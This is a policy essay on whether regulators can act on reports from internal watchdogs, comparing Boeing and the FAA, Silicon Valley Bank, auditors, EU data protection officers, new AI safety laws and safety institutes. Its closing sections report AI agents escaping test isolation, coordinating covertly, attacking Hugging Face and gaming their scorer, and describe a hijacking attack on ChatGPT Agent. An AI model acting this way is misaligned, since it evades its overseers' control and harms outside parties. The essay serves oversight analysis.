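Boeing's representatives knew things about MCAS that the FAA would have wanted to know. In 2013, one of them approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2016, another asked how repeated MCAS activation would affect pilots. Boeing made small adjustments and concluded that the design broke no requirement, and nobody told the FAA about the question. Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic".

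The representatives had no specific duty to pass such concerns on. Their job was to check whether the design met the FAA's requirements, and a worrying test result could fall outside those requirements. An inspector general who learned of an equally serious problem would have had to report it.

Some of Boeing's representatives were also afraid to report pressure. Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, at the height of the certification work, and more than 520 replied. Of those, 39% said they had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, but even if nobody who didn't reply had felt pressure, about one in seven of all the representatives had. Boeing's chief executive told Congress that 97% understood how to report pressure, but people who fear the consequences may still not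 report it.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which was hard on both Boeing and the FAA. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021, finding that the structure of Boeing's programme did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, a whistleblower named Kucera described having to test GE engines for the FAA while also preparing the same engines to pass.

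### An outnumbered regulator

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing would have struggled even if Boeing's representatives had been franker. An international review in 2019 counted 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. There was one FAA engineer for about every 60 Boeing representatives. Later staff counts were similar, and The Columbian reported 47. The FAA also delegated more of the work to Boeing as the certification went on, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by late 2016. The office did not learn that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in 2016 until after the first crash, although FAA test pilots in another office knew.

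The FAA failed the competence test because it had too few experienced people to understand what Boeing was doing. It also failed the independence test because Boeing could bypass it by answering its own representatives' questions internally.

The FAA's willingness to act was doubtful too. Senior FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including in a dispute about the MAX's rudder cables. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents from the certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, so that figure is a rough guide.

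The FAA had power over Boeing but seldom used enough of it. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 enforcement cases, and another $24 million if it broke the agreement. In 2018 Boeing made about $12 million in gross profit every five hours. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

The case for delegation is that American airlines became very safe while the FAA relied on it, with a single passenger death from 2010 to 2018. But that record excludes both 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad. A regulator can also delegate routine work and still keep the novel and dangerous parts for itself. The FAA had meant to do that, and at first it kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, but it later delegated them to Boeing.

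In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA a say over which employees a manufacturer appoints to do certification work on the agency's behalf. The act also made it unlawful for supervisors to interfere with these employees' work and protected their right to talk to the FAA. It allowed larger fines for undue pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Shortly afterwards, Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure.

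These changes dealt with the right problems, but the FAA was slow to use them. The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA had not made Boeing give enough detail about allegations of undue pressure, and that changes to the FAA's procedure had delayed the resolution of those allegations. FAA managers began a request to widen the Boeing programme's authority without knowing that investigations into pressure were under way.

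More FAA inspections had not solved the problem either. The agency audited Boeing and its suppliers more than 300 times over three years, when its rules required 54 audits. But inspectors largely chose what to examine, often picked areas they already knew, and rarely visited outside the weekday first shift. A panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, a few months after the last of those audits.

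Committees of both houses of Congress had asked the inspector general for that audit. Congress also got the FAA to listen to Ed Pierson, a former manager at Boeing's 737 factory. Three weeks before the second crash, Pierson had warned the company's directors about exhausted workers and rushed production, but none of them replied. He then wrote to the FAA, which interviewed him only after members of Congress had complained to its administrator at a public hearing. The committee found no evidence that the factory's problems caused either crash, but the FAA could not have known that without looking into them.

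### Silicon Valley Bank and its examiners

Banks have much closer contact with their regulators. A bank's internal auditors report to the board, as at other companies, but government examiners assess the audit department and can read its reports and working papers. Federal law forbids a bank to punish an employee for telling examiners about a possible violation. The auditors have no general duty to report problems to the examiners, but they would find it hard to conceal them.

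Examiners knew of many problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. The bank served technology start-ups and had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. It was then the second-biggest bank failure in US history, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*.

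Sixteen months before the bank failed, examiners told it to fix its weak "audit oversight of liquidity", meaning its checks on whether it could pay depositors who wanted their money. They classed this as needing immediate attention, according to a Federal Reserve table. In May 2022 they criticised the board, the risk managers and the internal audit department. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

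The Fed then took more than seven months to draft an informal agreement requiring the bank to improve its board oversight, risk management and internal audit. The bank failed before the Fed delivered the agreement, according to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*.

In the Federal Reserve's (2023) review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wrote that the bank's directors had failed to hold its managers to account and that the Fed's supervisors had not been forceful enough. The supervisors also underestimated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. But they had identified the weakness that mattered, and they had the legal power to limit the bank's growth or order changes.

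The examiners therefore failed mainly because they had little to gain by acting. Examiners who restrict a profitable bank make enemies and get little credit, like trustees who stop an AI model. The review also blamed a policy change inside the Fed that had encouraged a "less assertive supervisory approach", as quoted by Finadium. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

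Barr had reason to stress that explanation, because the change came before he took the job in July 2022. But the Fed's inspector general, who must by law review any bank failure that causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, also concluded in September 2023 that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth.

The supervisors' independence from the bank is harder to judge. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, whose staff supervised his bank. Fed rules kept such directors out of supervision, and the review did not blame him for the examiners' slowness. A company that cannot remove its regulator may still persuade legislators to weaken it, and Becker may have helped his bank more that way. In 2015 he urged Congress to exempt banks the size of his from the strictest rules, and in 2018 Congress loosened them.

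Secrecy removed another source of pressure. Banks may not publish what examiners tell them, so depositors and investors did not know that the Fed had so many unanswered complaints, and only the Fed could act on its findings. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a public warning about a bank's ability to pay could start the run that examiners fear.

One failure can't show that examiners are useless, because the problems they correct never make the news. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, offers better evidence. In 1983 a regional regulator of savings institutions moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, lost many of its staff and carried out far fewer examinations for a time. The institutions it oversaw took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, which suggests that even imperfect examiners restrain managers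 who expect to be examined.

### The auditor's one-day deadline

Outside auditors of listed American companies have a deadline for telling the regulator about a serious problem, unlike Boeing's representatives or a bank's internal auditors. Congress set this deadline in 1995 by adding Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The rule resembles the inspector general's seven-day letter, but it has a shorter deadline and a second reporting route if the first one fails.

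| Step | Seven-day letter | Section 10A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "particularly serious or flagrant" problem | A likely illegal act with a material effect on the accounts, which the company has not put right |
| First report | IG tells the agency head immediately | Auditor tells management and makes sure the audit committee knows |
| Time to fix the problem before the deadline starts | None | No fixed limit |
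| What starts the deadline | The IG's report to the agency head | The auditor's formal report to the board |
| Who tells the outside body | Agency head tells Congress | Company tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Deadline | 7 calendar days | 1 business day |
| If the first principal does nothing | IG can use other channels to Congress | Auditor must send its report to the SEC within 1 more business day |

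Judging by the last row, Section 10A looks like the stronger rule, because managers cannot stop the report by withholding it. An auditor who resigns must still send it. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over the report's contents.

But the SEC receives a report only if the auditor concludes that the illegal act materially affects the accounts, that neither managers nor directors have dealt with it properly, and that their failure would justify resigning or qualifying the audit opinion. Suppose an auditor discovers that a sales manager bribed an official to win a contract. If the board dismisses the manager and tightens the company's controls, and the auditor accepts this as enough, Section 10A does not require anyone to tell the SEC.

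Few reports have reached that stage. *Securities Exchange Act: Review of Reporting under Section 10A* (Government Accountability Office, 2003) counted 29 between January 1996 and May 2003. That is about four a year from thousands of listed companies, in a period that included the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals.

A low number could mean that the rule works, since directors who know an auditor can go to the SEC have a good reason to fix problems first. IGs rarely send seven-day letters either, and the threat of one can be enough. But *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, credited auditors with exposing only about 10% of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in those years, and employees with exposing 17%.

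In 2002, WorldCom's internal auditors found $3.8 billion of false accounting in accounts that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, took it to the audit committee, and the company announced it within days.

An outside auditor has a reason to be lenient because the company pays it and can replace it. Suppose an audit firm makes $3 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten more years. A report to the SEC that ended the relationship would cost the firm $30 million. If the penalty for being caught staying silent is $100 million, the firm would expect to lose less money by staying silent whenever it thinks the chance of getting caught is below 30%.

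The SEC itself does well on most of the tests. It can fine companies, it employs accountants who understand an auditor's report, and uncovering fraud is a large part of its job. It fails on independence, because the company can bypass it. The auditor who decides whether to report to the SEC depends on the company for next year's fee, and the conditions in the law give the auditor several defensible reasons not to report.

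### Europe's data protection officers

Data protection officers in the European Union have the job protection that auditors lack. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint one. The officer advises the organization, checks whether it follows the law and reports to its highest level of management.

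The company may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. It must provide the resources they need. The officer is the regulator's contact inside the company and can ask the regulator for advice without going through managers.

National law can add to this protection. In 2018 the German manufacturer Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer after about six months, saying it wanted to outsource the work. German law allows such a dismissal only for serious cause. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may give officers this extra protection, even when the reason for dismissal is unrelated to how they do their job, and a German court then confirmed that the dismissal was invalid. The inspectors general dismissed in 2025 have obtained nothing comparable.

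Regulators have also punished companies for choosing officers who, as at HEW, worked for the operations they had to inspect. Belgium's authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 in 2020 because its officer also ran its compliance, risk and audit departments, and so had to check their own decisions. In 2022 Berlin's authority announced a fine of €525,000 against a retail group's subsidiary, whose officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data for it.

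In 2023, 25 European regulators examined how data protection officers were faring and received more than 17,000 replies from organisations and officers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings those regulators together, published the results in January 2024. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and received no instructions about how to do their work. But the regulators also found that some officers had too few resources, other duties that conflicted with the role, or no regular access to top management. The real position may be somewhat worse, since respondents knew a regulator was asking.

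*GDPR: a culture of non-compliance?* (2024) reports a survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals by the advocacy group noyb. About 74% thought that a regulator who walked into an average company would find relevant violations. The respondents chose to take part, and noyb, which brings many privacy complaints against companies, has an interest in showing that enforcement is weak. Still, companies appoint these people to prevent violations, and most of them evidently thought that officers could keep their jobs without changing what their companies did.

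This is partly because the GDPR requires data protection officers to cooperate with the regulator, but not to report their own company's violations to it. Companies must report most data breaches within 72 hours, but an officer who warns managers that a product is unlawful and is overruled has done everything the law requires. Officers also owe the company confidentiality, which makes cautious officers less likely to go further.

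The regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, and Ireland's fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. But they are held back, more by a shortage of staff to pursue what they learn than by misunderstanding the law. In 2024 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff from the authorities of all 27 member states, and many described being short of money and staff and overwhelmed by complaints. An officer who knows this has less reason to risk their career by contacting a regulator. An AI company could copy the officers' job protection, but its watchdog would also need a duty to report serious findings and a regulator with enough staff to pursue them.

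## Do today's AI regulators have the power, interest and competence?

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers to report on the dangers of their models to a public authority. All four laws put this duty on the company, and none gives the company's internal watchdog its own channel for reporting to the authority.

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

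### What the authorities receive

The three state laws are similar. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework, meaning their own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control.

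The developer also has to report critical safety incidents to the state, in confidence.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
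| Illinois, SB 315 | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois deadline comes from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the fines come from *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

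All three states also want regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, which may be more capable than anything it has released. The default in California and New York is a summary every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services, but under the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the final text of the RAISE Act, the state has to agree to the new schedule.

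Incident reports will probably be rare, because the definition of an incident leaves out many near misses. In California and New York, the theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. Deception can count without any injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model got out of a badly configured test environment and broke into another company's computers, but nobody was hurt and the damage was modest, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

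The EU's AI Office gets more information from developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and, normally by the day of release, a detailed report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including theft of its weights, within five days.

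### A right to speak, but no duty

Of the state laws, SB 53 most explicitly protects an internal watchdog's staff. It covers employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. The head of a safety audit team would probably qualify.

However, an employee can choose not to use this right, whereas an inspector general has a duty to report. An inspector general can therefore tell managers that the law required the report. An employee who volunteers the same information will look disloyal to them, and may hesitate to do so for fear of missing a promotion.

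*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, points out other gaps. The law does not cover contractors, so an outside firm hired as a company's internal auditor would have no protection under it. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, but employees can also sue. Once they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway.

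New York's final AI safety law omits the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the state's general employment law already protects people who report a serious danger even to one person. Illinois requires confidential reporting channels and protects employees who use them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. EU law protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office opened an online channel for them in November 2025.

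A watchdog could still reach a regulator indirectly. In New York, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the company concludes that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A written finding from the watchdog would probably start that period. Managers would then break the law if they didn't tell the state within 72 hours, even if they disagreed with the finding.

### What Commitment 8 requires

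The EU Code deals most directly with the watchdog. Its eighth safety commitment requires a company to decide who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The Code suggests the following division.

| Responsibility | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Managing the risks day to day | Executives who run research or products |
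| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Giving assurance that it is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, supported by an audit team |

"Assurance" here means checking the company's risk management and telling the board, or another independent body, whether it is good enough. A company that follows the suggested division is presumed to meet this part of the commitment, though it can choose another. The company must provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. It also promises not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks.

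This would have prevented the arrangement at HEW, where investigators worked for the officials they were investigating. But the auditor still reports only to the board, which may have approved the decision under review. The Code does not require the auditor to send anything to the AI Office, even if the board ignores a serious warning.

The AI Office could ask for the reports instead. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information it needs to check a developer's compliance with the Act, and it can fine a company that refuses or gives false answers. That power plausibly covers internal audit reports. Regular requests would put the auditor in roughly the position of a bank's internal auditors, whose work government examiners can read. But the office would have to know that it should ask, and requiring the watchdog to notify the office would solve that problem.

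### Outside auditors in Illinois and California

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the company has complied with the law and assess its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the audit fee cannot depend on the result and that the auditor must have access to the material it reasonably needs.

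The law also sets requirements for publishing the auditor's report. That is a clear improvement on the White House Accord, under which audit reports can stay secret. If an auditor finds that managers have been ignoring the internal watchdog, people outside the company may learn about it. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, as Boeing paid the engineers who represented the FAA. A company could also pass the audit while taking a serious risk that its own framework allows.

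Accounts conflict on whether California passed its own law on AI auditors, SB 813, in 2026. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill "failed this session". The legislature's record, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), shows that it became law on 9 September 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, announced the signing.

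The confusion probably arose because legislators rewrote the bill heavily. LawAI describes an earlier version that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by an approved private organisation. Legislators dropped that protection, along with a proposed state commission on AI safety.

The law that passed does less. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Companies don't have to hire one, and those that do can pay it directly as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes to its funding, but it doesn't have to tell them what it found at any particular company.

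A companion law signed on the same day, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The agency can investigate an auditor's misconduct, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

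Both laws may improve the quality of auditors, which would be useful because Illinois will soon need them. But neither law helps an internal watchdog whose managers have ignored it.

### Fines that a company can afford

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and is trivial for larger companies. New York and Illinois cap fines for repeat violations at $3 million. Meta took in that much about every eight minutes in 2025, when its revenue was about $201 billion. The EU's maximum fine for Meta would be about $6 billion.

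Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue gains $100 million by skipping a test that its framework requires and releasing a model a month early. In California, the maximum fine for a single violation would be $1 million, so the developer would still gain $99 million even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. If the company's watchdog had a 0.8 probability of reporting the skipped test, as in the earlier example, the early release would lose money on average if the chance of the Commission imposing that fine after a report were above about 21%.

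Besides the fine, a lawsuit by an attorney general would embarrass the company and could lead customers to ask questions. It would also help shareholders who wanted to sue the directors. Delaware courts give directors a lot of room to make bad decisions, but not to break the law knowingly. Failing to follow a published framework is now illegal, and a watchdog's report could show that the directors knew it was happening.

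None of the state laws lets an authority stop a release because it thinks the model is too dangerous. New York comes closest. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the new office's costs. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it is more like registering a business than getting a safety licence.

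The Commission can go much further. If it has serious, well-founded concerns about a systemic risk, it can require a company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. These powers stop at the EU's borders, so a company could release the model elsewhere or keep using it in its offices in California. Losing a market of about 450 million people would still be a serious penalty for most developers. In the United States, the attorneys general of California and Delaware have some comparable influence over OpenAI because of promises it made when it reorganised, but not over its competitors.

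### Who would want to act?

California's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but it cannot fine anyone. LawAI notes that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Only the attorney general can sue, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the law has been broken. New York splits these roles in a similar way, though its new office must at least consider sending reports to the attorney general. Illinois has the best arrangement of the three, because incident reports go directly to the attorney general.

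All three attorneys general are elected, but if a company skipped a safety test and nobody was hurt, fining it would be harder to campaign on than a case like Meta's child-safety settlement.

Governors also want AI companies to invest in their states. In 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to change it. The changes cut the maximum fines by 90% and brought the law closer to California's.

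Companies can comply more easily when laws are similar, and the final version also set up a permanent office with broad power to make rules. That office could tighten the requirements over time without new legislation. It would therefore be unfair to call all the changes a surrender to the industry.

Politicians who regulate AI also risk attracting well-funded opponents. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund supported by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it would campaign against Alex Bores. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly and was running for Congress. But the industry is divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and later gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

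The AI Office has mixed interests because its job includes promoting European AI as well as policing it. Most of the companies it would have to confront are American, and the US government has objected strongly to European regulation of them. Despite these objections, the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law in December 2025. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. The fine came two years after the Commission opened the case, and a developer might release several models in that time.

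### Hiring people who understand the models

The Commission reported in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff. They included lawyers, economists and administrators, and many worked on promoting AI, which left far fewer to examine the most capable models. The office can also consult a panel of up to 60 independent scientists, who can formally alert it to a systemic risk. It has set aside about €9 million for outside technical help.

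That is a reasonable start for an office that has to read perhaps a few dozen model reports a year. It also looks better than the 45 people who oversaw Boeing for the FAA. But aircraft designs take years, while AI developers release major models every few months, so the office would have to reach a view quickly to affect a release.

Pay is a greater obstacle than headcount. By NPR's figures, Anthropic's employees hold an average of about $44 million each in shares. A few early employees probably hold much of the total, but no civil service can offer anything similar. The AI Office will have to depend on people who want to do public work or have already made their money.

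The states are starting further behind. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. In January 2026, LawAI recommended that both it and the attorney general's office get access to specialists who can evaluate AI incidents. New York's new office has more secure funding, because large developers must share its running costs. It is also part of a department that has long supervised banks and insurers. In Illinois, the private auditors the law relies on still have to build up much of their expertise before 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

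A state may be able to afford AI oversight. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that the register of auditors in an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That could pay for a few dozen specialists.

Regulators could also manage with less expertise if a company's watchdog explained problems to them, as inspectors general do for Congress. The AI Office and the states mostly hear from companies, and a company has little reason to explain what is wrong with its own tests.

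### What they have done so far

An early test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

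The case shows how hard the law may be to enforce. A company writes its own framework, so it can argue about what the framework means, and it can rewrite an inconvenient passage if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. An internal watchdog could have recorded how staff understood the rule before the release, making it harder for managers to reinterpret it afterwards.

The public will get little detail about other incidents in California. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual summary by 1 January 2027, and the information in it must be anonymous, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Commission's new powers date only from August 2026. It does not have to announce its requests for information, so outsiders cannot easily judge how actively it is using those powers.

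In September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them, for instance by exaggerating how safe a product is. It does not license AI models, and an investigation alone does not require a company to change anything.

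An FTC settlement covering AI safety might give a watchdog some job security and a regular obligation to a regulator, which is much of what present laws leave out. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier promise to the agency about privacy. It also had to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent committee of its board could remove. The officers had to certify to the FTC every quarter that the company was following its privacy programme.

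Whether the FTC would ask for this depends partly on the president, who can now dismiss its commissioners at will. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, after President Trump told it in his AI Action Plan to review earlier cases that might burden innovation. The FTC may pursue a similar case under a different president, but a watchdog could not count on that.

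### Can a report to a weak regulator still help?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often control the agencies meant to regulate them, because companies care more about the rules than voters do. Economists call this regulatory capture. New York's reduced fines fit the theory. The changes to SB 813 are mixed evidence because they removed a planned state commission but also the protection from lawsuits that developers could have earned. Even a regulator that avoids capture may not understand the technology well enough to challenge a developer. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and doubts that disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk.

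Defenders of these laws reply that disclosure comes first. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California's approach as building the evidence that later regulation will need. Companies may also behave better because they have to report, even when the authority receiving the report does little with it.

Other industries provide some support for this. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied Massachusetts water suppliers after a new rule made the larger ones mail customers an annual report on contaminants. Those larger suppliers reduced their violations of water standards by 30% to 44%. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Hans Christensen and colleagues found that when American mining companies had to include their safety records in their financial reports,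 injuries at their mines fell, even though the records were already public.

But customers and investors could read those reports. The incident reports and summaries of internal risks that AI companies send to California and New York are exempt from the states' public records laws. The exemption is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helped someone attack a power company could help the next attacker. The evidence from water and mining therefore applies better to the frameworks that companies publish, and to the Illinois audits, than to these confidential reports.

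Confidential reports can still make it riskier for managers to ignore a watchdog. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If managers told the state that a model was safe, a written warning from their own auditor would make it much harder to argue that the statement met this exception. But the law might also tempt managers to ask the auditor to put less in writing. A legislature could prevent this by requiring each quarterly summary to include the watchdog's own assessment, which managers could comment on but not edit, just as agency heads can comment on but not edit an inspector general's report.

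## Can government safety institutes and outside evaluators play it?

A watchdog's report is of little use unless the people who receive it can understand it. Government safety institutes and outside evaluators both employ people who can. The institutes test AI models but do not license or fine their makers. Outside evaluators are private organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety controls. But both mostly see what a company agrees to show them.

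### Two institutes that test by agreement

The British government set up its AI safety institute in November 2023, inside its science and technology department. No act of Parliament created the institute, and it had no legal right to demand a model from a developer. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. On the same day, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services, so the department that funds the institute also hopes to become Anthropic's customer.

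The US institute also dates from late 2023. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce, and Congress initially provided up to $10 million for it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. In June 2025, the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. That October, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* still listed formal authorisation for CAISI among the things safety advocates should seek from Congress. An office without a statute is easy to close, as happened to that of the Agriculture Department's first inspector general.

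Both institutes have shown that they can find problems a company has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites.

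OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the reports, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it models with some protections removed, let it read internal policies and met its staff every week. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with changes that included retraining models.

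OpenAI chose these examples, and in each case it wanted the same thing as the institute. A company loses almost nothing by fixing a security flaw in a day, but it would lose much more by withholding a model. If an institute agreed with the company's watchdog that a model should not be released, the company could still release it under a voluntary agreement. It could also refuse to share its next model with the institute, though it might hesitate to offend a government that buys its products.

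In July 2026, agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) in the UK institute's own cyber tests took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The institute published an incident report, even though readers were bound to ask how well it had contained the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers a much larger case of the same kind at OpenAI, links to that report as a sign that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards.

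### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software store. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test, and they were trying to trick the program that scored them.

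Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the other.

The agreement excluded the questions that an internal watchdog would most need help with. METR could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. A month earlier, The Decoder reported, METR had said that a full inquiry should trace the causes and judge the remedies, and that this could take weeks or months.

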